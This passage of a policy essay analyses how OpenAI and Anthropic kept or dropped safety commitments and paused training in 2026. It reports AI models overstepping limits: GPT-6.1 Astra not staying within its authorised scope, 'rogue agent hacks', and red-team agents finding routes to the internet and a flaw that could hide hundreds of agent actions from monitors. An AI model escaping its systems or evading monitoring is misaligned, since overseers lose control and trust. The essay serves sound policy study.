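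Google DeepMind's 2025 provision on risks that competitors have already created likewise makes its limit depend partly on what the least careful company does. OpenAI's version at least requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, the model that tested its framework most severely.

### The decisions on Astra

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that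 the company would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said the hold had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The new monitoring added computing costs equal to about 20% of the work it monitored. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach in July, so the threshold alone may not have been enough to cause it.

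OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026) but initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

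Whether this limit held depends on what OpenAI had promised. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for a Critical model but allowed release once OpenAI's leadership judged that they "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm. The new safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI published the test score but no failure rate that would have prevented release.

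OpenAI made a stricter decision later that month, holding back a finished product instead of releasing it with the best safeguards available. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards, which concern whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

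### How the pauses ended

The summer's incidents affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies responded differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary because of the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

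OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and some ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI said it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

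OpenAI decided for itself when the systems were safe enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker result than finding no route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

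Anthropic said its next delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety work and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, so the outcome was still unknown in early December.

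### Why some limits held

| Case | What prompted it | Known cost or delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, 2025 | A threshold in its policy | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Applied, with a narrower security standard |
| Anthropic's higher safety levels | Future thresholds | Possibly an indefinite pause | Replaced before they applied |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | A threshold and an incident | Several weeks | Released with limits on cyber features |
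| Anthropic's summer pause | Incidents | Several weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI's September pause | An incident | 11 days | Training resumed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | The planned October release | Shelved |
| Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Training due in January |

Only the first and third cases clearly show a company applying a capability threshold it had published in advance. The other pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without having promised to. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about whether fixed promises last.

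The burden of keeping each commitment seems to best explain which ones held, especially whether the company could foresee an end to the delay. If three months separate two leading companies, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the gap and a six-week pause nearly half. Waiting for security that nobody yet knows how to build could use up all of it. Anthropic kept the limit it could meet without too great a burden and withdrew the ones it might never have met alone.

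Incidents prompted several of the pauses. They also gave companies a specific problem to fix, such as a gap in network security, and so a natural point to resume. But Anthropic's November delay suggests that an incident is not always necessary, and a pause prompted by a serious incident would come too late if that incident were the catastrophe itself.

The effect of publicity is harder to assess. By the time Anthropic announced its November delay, protesters had gathered outside its headquarters and a coalition had declared the company unsafe. The announcement may also have pleased investors, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One day's trading can't prove that investors reward caution, but it weakens the assumption that they always punish it. Public records also overstate how often companies stop, because companies announce pauses more readily than decisions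 not to pause.

Making commitments precise helped less than might be expected. The Critical threshold was specific enough that OpenAI responded before it was certain Astra had crossed it. But Anthropic's precise testing rules did not last a year, and none of the companies' later pauses had a published numerical test for when to resume.

### What the record supports

Supporters of qualified duties can cite Anthropic's explanation that it had promised safeguards that might be impossible for one company to build, and so replaced them with goals that were "difficult but still achievable". They can argue that a law demanding the impossible would also fail, so legislators should require the best that developers can practicably do.

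Supporters of thresholds that apply to all developers draw the opposite conclusion from the same document. Anthropic withdrew its promise largely because its rivals had not made the same one, and the new policy recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Amodei has since proposed a law under which regulators could block training as well as release. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. That difference roughly indicates how much more caution a company might accept if its competitors had to do the same, though proposing a long wait is easier than observing one.

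An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would link companies' pauses directly. When one developer's model failed tests for dangerous abilities, others would hear about it and pause related work until they had adequate precautions. The voluntary version relies on public pressure, so a company could continue if it thought its own safeguards were good enough, as Anthropic did in August. A legal requirement would remove that choice, but it would also stop companies that had already solved the problem unless the law let them prove they had.

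The record supports fixed thresholds for all developers more than it supports duties that require only what is practicable, at least for dangers that developers know how to reduce. Companies kept to limits that delayed them by weeks, and a shared rule would make such delays less of a competitive disadvantage by holding back their rivals too. A duty on all developers to do what is practicable would also reduce competitive pressure, but it would not have required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra if the company had already done everything practicable to align it.

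Common thresholds would not solve Anthropic's other two problems, which are ambiguous test results and security that does not exist. If legislators required protection against the most capable states, every developer might have to stop for years. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind, so American companies could probably all delay for several months without losing their lead. An open-ended delay would require an international agreement or a willingness to fall behind. Amodei rejects a general stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

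The pauses also show that a law must specify who decides when a developer may resume. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each made that decision themselves, under pressure to resume. Even if a threshold applied to every company, a developer could judge its safeguards too optimistically unless someone outside the company had to confirm that they worked.
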